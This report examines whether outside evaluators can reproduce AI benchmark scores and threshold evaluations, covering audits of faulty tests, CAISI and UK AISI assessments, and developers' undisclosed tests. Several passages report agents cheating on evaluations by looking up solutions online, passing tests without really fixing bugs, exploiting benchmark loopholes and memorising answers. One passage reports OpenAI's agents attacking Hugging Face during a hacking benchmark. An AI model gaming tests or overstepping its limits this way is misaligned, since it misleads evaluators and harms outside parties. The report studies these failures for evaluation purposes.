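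Whether GPT-5.6 Luna beats Claude Opus 4.8 depends on which scores are compared. Luna leads by 5.4 points in OpenAI's chart and by 1.6 points when each company's own score is used, but trails by 3.2 points on the leaderboard.

R&D World describes Claude Fable 5 as having the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic reports scores of 84.3% for Fable and 88.0% for Mythos. If the weights are the same, the gap must come from chance or software around the model, such as safeguards that make Fable refuse some security tasks.

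The best models' scores now depend less on the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.3% in Terminus 2 on Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* and 87.4% in Codex on the public leaderboard. The scaffold mattered more for older models, and a company's own product was not always better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 73.9% in Terminus 2 and 65.8% in Google's command-line product.

Version 2.1 corrects errors in the test. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Some tasks relied on outside software that had changed, some gave the agent too little memory or time, and some had instructions that did not match the tests. One task required a PostgreSQL query but was tested with Spark SQL, a different system.

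The repairs raised scores by up to 12 points, but the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed. Comparisons between scaffolds were less stable. On the faulty version 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% in Terminus 2 and 58.0% in Claude Code. On the repaired version, it scored 63.8% in Terminus 2 and 70.1% in Claude Code. An outsider who had tried both scaffolds on version 2.0 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which one suited Claude, even with accurate measurements. In Snorkel AI's comparison of 14 combinations, the repairs added an average of 7.1 points in companies' own products and 2.5 in Terminus 2.

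Developers and outsiders have since moved to version 4.0, which has 66 tasks. When OpenAI launched Astra, it reported scores of 57.9% for Astra, 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 52.6% for Claude Opus 5. As with its ARC-AGI-3 figures, OpenAI reported the best result at any reasoning effort, so an outsider who tests only one setting may not match it.

Outside evaluators also disagree with each other. Snorkel AI lists Kimi K3.1 Pro third at 60.9%, while Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* puts it first at 67.2%. The gap is about four tasks.

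Cheating remains a problem because the agents can use the internet. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* reports that users found several cases of cheating on version 2.0, either by agents or by the people who submitted them. The maintainers now require a full transcript of every successful attempt and give no credit when an agent finds the solution online.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

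OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or instructions of 82 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests rejected correct solutions that differed from the original in some detail. One task involves changing the diagrams of Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the instructions don't mention that name, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for features that the instructions don't mention. In the SymPy task described earlier, for example, the instructions mention only one of the three bugs that the original patch fixed,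 but the tests cover all three.

Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025 that 5 to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty. OpenAI's audit found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI checked only tasks that o3 often failed.

The audit also looked for contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the instructions for some tasks. Gemini could reproduce a task's instructions and complete fix from its identification number alone. The published examples show that the models had memorized some tasks, but not how many.

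Memory seems to affect the scores. A model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in Vals AI's run, so it failed only about 15 tasks and must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. It may have remembered the answers, guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code, or solved tasks that OpenAI's reviewers thought were nearly impossible. Running the same tasks again independently cannot show which explanation is correct.

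OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI's researchers, helped by AI agents that could run the code, judged 200 of the flagged tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of all public tasks. Engineers, five per task, reviewed the same flagged tasks and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of all public tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

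Some of these faults make a task too easy. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was tests that miss incomplete solutions, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Most of the remaining faults make a task unfairly hard. By either count, a model that passed every task except the unfairly hard ones would score about 75 to 77%. The developers report higher scores, 80.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the same question applies here as to the scores on SWE-bench Verified.

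OpenAI had a commercial reason to discredit the benchmark, because its best model trailed Anthropic's. Morph lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 64.6%, about 15 points behind Claude Fable 5. But an outside researcher reached a similar conclusion. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of the whole public set that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The researcher raised the problem with the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

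Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Morph reports that Scale released a second version with 642 public tasks in September 2026.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

METR checked whether patches that pass the hidden tests are good enough to use. It hired four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to add them to the project. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. After adjusting for how strict the reviewers were, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

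To account for disagreement among reviewers, METR also showed them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already accepted. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore score 50%. On this scale, the models' average was 24 percentage points lower than their average score on the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

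Reviewers rejected some patches for poor style, but others did not fix the bug or broke other code. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of better work, since each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer can usually revise a patch after a review. The reviewers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the original patches.

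OpenAI found that the tests reject good solutions, and METR found that they accept bad ones. METR also checked 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, and found a valid patch for only one bug. These findings can all be true because the two organizations looked at different tasks, and OpenAI chose those that o3 kept failing, where faulty tests should be most common. A model's patch can also be wrong on a task whose tests are faulty.

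METR used the AI patches from Epoch AI's published runs, so it could study a new question without repeating the tests. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

Newer benchmarks try to measure what METR's reviewers judged. FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, grades agents on whether a project's maintainers would accept their work. OpenAI tested Astra on FrontierCode with added instructions to write "clean, mergeable code" and avoid unnecessary files, so an outsider who left those instructions out could get a different score. OpenAI says it did not tune this prompt for the benchmark and that Codex includes a similar one.

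## What do government institutes find when they test models themselves?

Government institutes rerun public tests, as other outsiders do, but they also write tests that developers have never seen. The most detailed results come from CAISI, the US government's testing centre. In 2026 it reproduced three scores that Chinese developers had published for two models, and its results matched each time. On tests CAISI chose itself, however, both models looked weaker than their developers had suggested.

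### Reproduce a score, then change the tests

CAISI's recent public evaluations cover Chinese models, starting in autumn 2025 with NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The developers publish the weights of most of these models, so CAISI can run them on servers it controls. This avoids the faults at hosting companies that lowered open models' scores in Epoch AI's experiments.

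CAISI runs the model with the settings its developer recommends and repeats a test whose result the developer has published, usually GPQA Diamond. A match indicates that the model is running properly. This step mainly checks CAISI's own setup. Epoch's study had already found that developers' GPQA scores were about right, so a large shortfall would more likely come from a wrong setting than from a false claim.

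CAISI runs a set of benchmarks that it says it chose before seeing any results. The set has changed over time. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, CAISI (2025) used eight benchmarks, most of them entirely public. It also reported a GPQA score of 86.9% for GPT-5, compared with 85.7% from OpenAI and 84.5% from Epoch, a range of 2.4 points.

By spring 2026 the set included two held-out tests: PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2. In PortBench, an agent receives a command-line program written in one language and must rewrite it in another. The score is the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes.

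### DeepSeek V4 Pro

In DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro performed roughly as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro in April and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond. It then ran nine benchmarks in five fields and found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| Benchmark | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
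|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (held out) | Software | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
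| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

The difference between two months and eight came from the choice of tests. CAISI did not report that any of DeepSeek's figures were false, and it confirmed the one it repeated. In CAISI's table, V4 Pro averages 90.6% on the five science and mathematics tests, compared with 88.8% for Opus 4.6. On the other four tests, V4 Pro averages 49% and Opus 4.6 averages 62%. A developer could publish only the five science and mathematics results, all of them accurate, and show its model ahead.

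Test secrecy does not explain all of V4 Pro's lag behind Opus 4.6. V4 Pro trailed by 16 points on PortBench but only 5 on SWE-bench Verified, where many models have been exposed to some of the answers. This is consistent with public scores overstating V4 Pro's ability, though PortBench is also a different and harder kind of task. However, V4 Pro also trailed by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking puzzles that CAISI describes as public.

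CAISI's chart comparing the two sets of evidence is selective, because it puts the benchmarks DeepSeek chose beside only those CAISI benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged. The eight-month estimate is fairer because it uses all of CAISI's benchmarks, including the mathematics tests on which V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6.

### From test scores to months

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrows item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as a question. It gives model i an ability θᵢ and task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

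pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73% chance if its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty.

It then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro gets 800 points, Opus 4.6 gets 999 and GPT-5.5 gets 1,260. Opus 4.6's 199-point lead over V4 Pro makes its odds of success about 3.1 times as high. On a task where V4 Pro has a 50% chance, Opus 4.6 should have a 76% chance. Where V4 Pro has a 95% chance, Opus 4.6 should have just over 98%, so it is hard to tell from easy tests which model is stronger.

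The main advantage is that the models don't all have to take the same tests. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks and used the fitted model to estimate its score on the whole benchmark, so the 32% in the table is partly a prediction.

The formula implies that a model with higher ability has a better chance on every task, yet V4 Pro outscored Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks. Some of those leads are small enough to be luck, but a single ability score still cannot describe a model that is strong in mathematics and weak at long tasks. The formula is also designed for answers that are either right or wrong, while PortBench gives partial credit, and CAISI has not explained how it handles that.

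CAISI gives the five fields equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test in the table, may account for a fifth of the estimate. Each of the three mathematics tests would count for a third as much as ARC-AGI-2.

CAISI gives V4 Pro's ability a margin of error of 28 points. If GPT-5 also scores near 800, as the comparison implies, American models gained about 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. At that pace, 28 points is less than a month of progress. The margin covers only random error, and choosing different tests changed the estimate by six months.

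### GLM-5.2

CAISI used the same method on GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

This time CAISI reproduced two of the developer's scores, on GPQA Diamond and on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition. CAISI ran a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers, so the check also tested whether compression had hurt performance. The matching scores suggested that it had done little harm.

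CAISI's mathematics tests show that a replication can depend heavily on the developer's prompt. Z.ai publishes a prompt that asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. CAISI used it, and reports that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro on two of the three mathematics benchmarks, by 1.5 and 2.1 points. Without it, GLM-5.2 would have trailed on all three. Prompts do not matter this much on every simple test, since Epoch found that they made little difference on GPQA.

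Z.ai had said that on standard coding benchmarks GLM-5.2 stood between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI's results were less favourable:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3% | 73.6% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (held out) | 41.7% | 43.8% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on the public test and 19 on the private one. The PortBench gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GLM-5.2 also scored well below the 60% that Opus 4.6 scored on PortBench in CAISI's May report. Z.ai assumed in its claim that the models used similar numbers of tokens, while CAISI gave every model the same fixed budget, so the two comparisons differ in more than their tests.

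Z.ai published no results for cybersecurity, resistance to hijacking or safeguards against misuse. CAISI tested all three but had no developer scores to compare with its own. These areas are the most relevant to threshold conclusions.

### Answers that agents looked up

A reproducible score can still be wrong if the agent finds the answer instead of working it out. In November 2025 CAISI published a review of the transcripts from its earlier agent tests. A language model searched the transcripts for suspicious behaviour, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating.

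Some agents had looked up solutions online. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises from past competitions, the review found three cases where GPT-5 had solved a task with a solution posted online, and one such case for o3. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 had read a later version of the software, which contained the fix, in two of 498 tasks. CAISI had left the internet connection on so that agents could install the tools they needed.

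The effect on the scores was small. Two tasks out of 498 change a score by 0.4 percentage points. Three of Cybench's 40 tasks would change it by 7.5 points in a single pass, but CAISI ran some models through the test several times, so the real effect was probably smaller. The review also reported that o4-mini passed five SWE-bench tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug, and that several models found loopholes in CVE-Bench, another hacking test.

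CAISI concluded that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, although attempts were much more common. It warned that its search tool could have missed cases. The newest model it reviewed was GPT-5, and later agents seem better at finding answers. Cursor, for example, measured the effect at nine points for Claude Opus 4.8.

Reading the transcripts can catch this kind of cheating, and a private test like PortBench makes the cheating harder because nobody has posted its hidden test cases.

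### Objections to CAISI's conclusions

CAISI's reproduction step is weakest for agent benchmarks, where its findings matter most. GPQA Diamond requires no tools, so if a server passed on a model's tool requests incorrectly, the model's GPQA score could still match the developer's while its scores on PortBench and SWE-bench Verified fell. CAISI does not report reproducing a developer's agent score for either V4 Pro or GLM-5.2.

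Its scaffold raises a similar doubt. CAISI runs every model in the standard agent loop of Inspect, the UK government's evaluation software, and plain scaffolds have understated some models' scores on SWE-bench Pro by 7 to 16 points. CAISI also limits each SWE-bench Verified attempt to 500,000 "weighted" tokens, counting output in full, new input at 23% and all input at 2%. An attempt that used Epoch's whole allowance would come to at least 900,000 weighted tokens. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', and suggests that prompts, scaffolds and budgets are the likely reasons.

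CAISI applies the same conditions to every model, which protects the ranking only if those conditions hurt all models about equally. The earlier results from coding agents suggest that they often don't. However, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 scored about 75% on SWE-bench Verified with this scaffold, so the scaffold did not stop them from working.

Outsiders cannot check PortBench. CAISI said in May that it would publish a detailed description, but its July report still described the benchmark in only two sentences. ARC-AGI-2 gives some independent support, since an outside nonprofit owns it and V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by a similar margin there.

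Choosing the tests in advance stops CAISI from dropping results it dislikes, but it does not make the choice neutral. CAISI also changed the tests between reports. The July report leaves out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest tests, and adds ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. CAISI does not explain either change, and the lags it reports for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are based on slightly different sets of tests.

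Some doubts about CAISI concern its position in the government. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which has considered trade restrictions on several Chinese AI companies, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. A department considering such restrictions has an interest in how its own agency ranks those companies' products.

Some of CAISI's findings go against that interest. It found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. It called GLM-5.2 more resistant to hijacking than the other open-weight models it tested. It also published its reproductions of both developers' scores.

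Estimates from outside the government also put Chinese models months behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) cites Epoch's estimate that GLM-5.3 trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months, and Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind the leaders. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi put Moonshot's newer model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, also writes that evaluations have consistently shown a lag over the past year, though she argues that American anxiety about China depends on much more than benchmarks.

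Other measures make the gap look much smaller. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3% in October, based on scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model on LiveBench, a single set of questions and puzzles. A model can be close in points on one benchmark and still lag by months overall. In CAISI's table, V4 Pro comes within one point of Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond but is still several months behind on the full set.

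### Kimi K3 and the UK institute

AISI, the UK institute, worked with CAISI to assess Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model's release had just unsettled American companies. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding on Arena (formerly LMArena).

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with leading American models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target program in any of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20 on average.

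The institutes also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached 28.5 steps on average, and the two most reliable completed it six and seven times out of ten. With so few attempts, the difference between one success and six could conceivably be due to chance, so the average number of steps is better evidence. The simulated network had no defenders and models were not penalized for triggering alarms, so the results are weak evidence of how models would perform against well-protected companies.

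This is consistent with the Arena result, because building web pages and attacking software are different skills. According to Straight Arrow News, Moonshot itself said that Kimi K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

The assessment does not mention reproducing any score that Moonshot had published. The weights were not yet public, so the institutes could not download them as CAISI had with GLM-5.2, and they ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

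The document also includes an unplanned replication of one of CAISI's own scores. It gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24.4% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's report from six days earlier gave 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9. If the new run was about as precise, the gap is a little larger than chance would usually produce. The later document does not explain the difference.

For the American models in these tests, the reports offer even less to compare. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, and for GPT-5.5:

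| Benchmark | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57.2% | 40.7% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 65.6% | 70.5% |

Mythos Preview was clearly better at developing exploits, while GPT-5.5's lead on the puzzles was small enough to be due to chance. CAISI did not compare either model's results with the figures in its developer's system card, although it had done this for Z.ai's claims about coding. It also tested both models with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot do.

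The joint assessment of Kimi K3 also leaves out the developer's own scores. In system cards, AISI tends to contribute vulnerability findings rather than checks of capability scores. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Such findings help developers fix the vulnerabilities but do not confirm the capability scores in the same cards.

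The two institutes used to publish more about American models. NIST lists two joint pre-release tests from when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. AISI now has almost six times as much money as CAISI, according to Transformer. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the ratio at about eight, with CAISI receiving $10 million a year.

### The end of CAISI's public reports

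In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally. Its GLM-5.2 report still came out on 17 July (NIST, 2026), and the Kimi K3 assessment, which appears to be the last, followed six days later.

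By November the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the centre had stopped publishing its research. The Associated Press also reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

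The centre still helps to write tests. In October its partner Scale AI, a private company, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions about knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale had tested about 30 models on it and withheld the questions so that developers could not train on them. Scale published the results itself.

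## What stops outsiders from rerunning the evaluations behind threshold conclusions?

To decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, developers mostly rely on things outsiders lack, such as secret questions, a version of the model that answers dangerous requests, or the company's own code and staff. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes at least 29 tests and expert assessments in the three areas OpenAI's policy covers. Outsiders could attempt eight of them, two outside organisations ran another nine, and the remaining twelve stayed inside OpenAI. The main evidence in Anthropic's public summary for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, includes no benchmark that an outsider could identify and run.

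### The evidence behind two models

The table sorts OpenAI's evaluations of Astra. A test counts as public if anyone can get its tasks, even if OpenAI changed them. It counts as an outside run if a named organisation ran it on Astra. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that also tested GPT-5, did the outside runs in biology. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models' hacking ability, did those in cybersecurity.

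| Area | Public | Outside run | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry (treated as High, not Critical) | ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Virology troubleshooting, VCT-v2, Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, WCB, ReproBAIT, Advanced Screening Evasion | Tacit knowledge, TroubleshootingBench, AAV capsid packaging, SHP2 protein function, coronavirus cell entry, phage–plasmid co-evolution |
| Cybersecurity (Critical) | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro, SRE-Bench | FrontierCyber, CyScenarioBench, Atomic Challenges | Private version of ExploitBench, Sandbox Bench, attack on a browser, attack on an operating system |
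| AI self-improvement | NanoGPT, PostTrainBench Lite, MLE-Bench Revised | None in OpenAI's list of five tests | Research debugging, KernelGen 1P |
| **Total** | **8** | **9** | **12** |

The table leaves out two biology tests that OpenAI was retiring and reported for the last time.

Even when an evaluation is public, OpenAI may have run a somewhat different version of it. OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones, cut PostTrainBench to 12 combinations of model and task, and halved its time limit. It also added its own grading to SEC-bench Pro because the public grader could not reliably trace a crash to the right source files.

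The public cyber tests did little to settle the threshold conclusion. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, and OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and broke in through another published flaw it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a private version of the benchmark from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

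A model can reach the Critical level, one above High, by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's most direct evidence comes from two assessments by its own experts. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser build that lacked some of the usual protections, then another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained extra privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

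Irregular's results are less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of results may still be compatible, because Irregular tested the model without public internet access, while OpenAI allowed web access and up to 64 helper agents. Outsiders can't check this yet because OpenAI is withholding the names of the products it attacked, which may still be vulnerable.

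For Opus 5.5, Anthropic (2026) gives its main reasons in a summary on its Transparency Hub. The summary has no threshold conclusion on cybersecurity.

| Conclusion about Opus 5.5 | Evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|
| AI research: threshold not crossed | Engineering problems from Anthropic's own work | Undisclosed |
| | Pace of Anthropic's AI progress | Undisclosed |
| | METR's tests | Outside run |
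| Known chemical and biological weapons: treated as able to help | Comparison with earlier models | Undisclosed |
| New chemical and biological weapons: threshold not crossed | Evaluations compared with those of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Undisclosed |
| | Attempts by experts to use the model for such work | Undisclosed |

Anthropic's main reasons include no public tests, one outside run and five undisclosed kinds of evidence. These counts don't cover every test Anthropic ran, and the full system card describes the testing at greater length.

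Anthropic also applies these results to other models. It concludes that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 fall short of the AI research threshold because Opus 5.5 does and they are no more capable than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise starts from the finding that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. This reasoning is sound if the stronger model's result is right, but a mistake in testing that model would carry over to the others.

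### Dangerous questions

Publishing some tests would itself be risky, because a good question about why a virology experiment failed contains practical advice on making it work. Usually a vetted organisation holds the questions and runs the tests instead, as SecureBio does.

SecureBio's work on Astra comes close to replicating a threshold evaluation. OpenAI tested the model on 322 of SecureBio's virology questions and reports a score of 55.8%, which seems to count refusals as wrong. SecureBio reports 57.8% on what appears to be the same test, but it excludes questions that Astra refused to answer. OpenAI also reports 63.1% with every refusal counted as a success, so Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions, and OpenAI's score under SecureBio's rule would be about 60.2%. The remaining gap of 2.4 points could easily be chance. All these scores are far above OpenAI's 31% threshold, which is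 roughly the score of a virologist at the 80th percentile.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a test's questions private and publishing its design. The College Board does this with the SAT, the American university entrance test, publishing detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST tests face-recognition products on data that the suppliers don't see.

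OpenAI publishes details of its biology tests, including the number of questions, the experts' scores and the thresholds, but keeps the questions secret. This keeps them off the internet, but OpenAI still has the questions used to test its own model. The SAT and the NIST test, by contrast, withhold the questions from whoever is taking the test. An outside custodian solves only part of the problem, because the questions still pass through the developer's servers, as ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles do. Truong and colleagues point out that a company could log all of an exam, while a student can remember only a little of it.

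Hacking tests may need to be secret only for a while. Of Sandbox Bench's 22 targets, 21 involve a flaw that was unknown to the software's makers. OpenAI could publish the targets once the makers have fixed the flaws. Outsiders would then have a short time to use them before the flaws appear in new models' training data.

Hacking tests can be dangerous to run. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while working on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a public benchmark. The updated version of ExploitGym keeps the test environment offline, but a university group running it on a model like Astra would still need well-isolated machines and someone watching them.

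### A model without its safeguards

Refusals can change whether a model appears to cross a threshold. OpenAI's unpublished test of tacit laboratory knowledge has 60 questions and a threshold of 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly (63%). OpenAI also reports a score of 90%, which counts refusals and evasive answers as successes, so there must have been 16 of these. An outsider testing the ordinary model would put it below the threshold, while OpenAI puts it above. Which is right depends on whether Astra would have got at least ten of those 16 questions correct if it had answered fully.

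OpenAI's rule suits a cautious conclusion because it cannot understate the model's knowledge, but it raises the score whenever a model refuses more often. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores to safety training rather than greater ability.

The more direct way around refusals is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained to answer requests the public version refuses. OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only version of Astra, and CAISI has tested American models with some safeguards switched off. In ReproBAIT, a test in which agents try to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, the helpful-only Astra reached 83% of the published performance across six tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

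Helpful-only access made little difference on the three new tests that OpenAI uses for the Critical level in biology:

| Test | Astra | Helpful-only version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP2 protein function | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Phage–plasmid co-evolution (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

An outsider with the ordinary model would have reached the same conclusion on all three tests, but can't rerun them because they use unpublished laboratory data. A rerun also wouldn't check the thresholds, which OpenAI set after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, using an approach it calls preliminary. A second measurement could confirm that Astra scores 0.42 on coronavirus cell entry, but not that a model becomes dangerous at 0.75.

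Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with different safeguards. Anthropic ran its threshold evaluations on Mythos, which only approved users can get, while the public uses Fable. OpenAI also planned to limit Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers at first. An evaluator admitted to either group would get closer to the model the developer tested, though Mythos still has some safeguards.

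Developers have good reason to be careful with these versions, since a stolen copy would be dangerous. They can let evaluators use the model on the company's servers without handing over the file, but the developer still controls who gets access, for how long and on what terms. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has encrypted Astra's checkpoints and tightened access to them, which probably makes outside testing harder to arrange.

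### Trials with people

A biological threshold usually concerns what a person could do with the model's help. A quiz measures that only indirectly, so OpenAI runs laboratory studies with people. It notes that further studies could overturn its decision to treat Astra as High. Outsiders can't easily repeat such a study because they would need a laboratory, volunteers and a lot of time, and their volunteers would differ from OpenAI's.

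Outsiders can run their own trials instead. In one that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory work with or without AI help. The success rates were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, consistent with four successes among 77 people and five among 76.

The trial had so few successes that the 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from about nine points in favour of working without AI to about six points in favour of AI. AI help could therefore have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. A trial with a good chance of detecting a doubling would need about 640 people, more than four times as many as this one had.

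Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025, so their result is weak evidence about Astra or Opus 5.5. Trials may be more useful for checking the cheaper tests. If novices gain little from a model that beats experts on troubleshooting questions, those questions probably overstate the danger.

Even developers don't run human tests on every model. Anthropic used only automated tests for Haiku 5.5's abilities in biology, because the model is not at the frontier.

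### Company code, internal data and staff judgement

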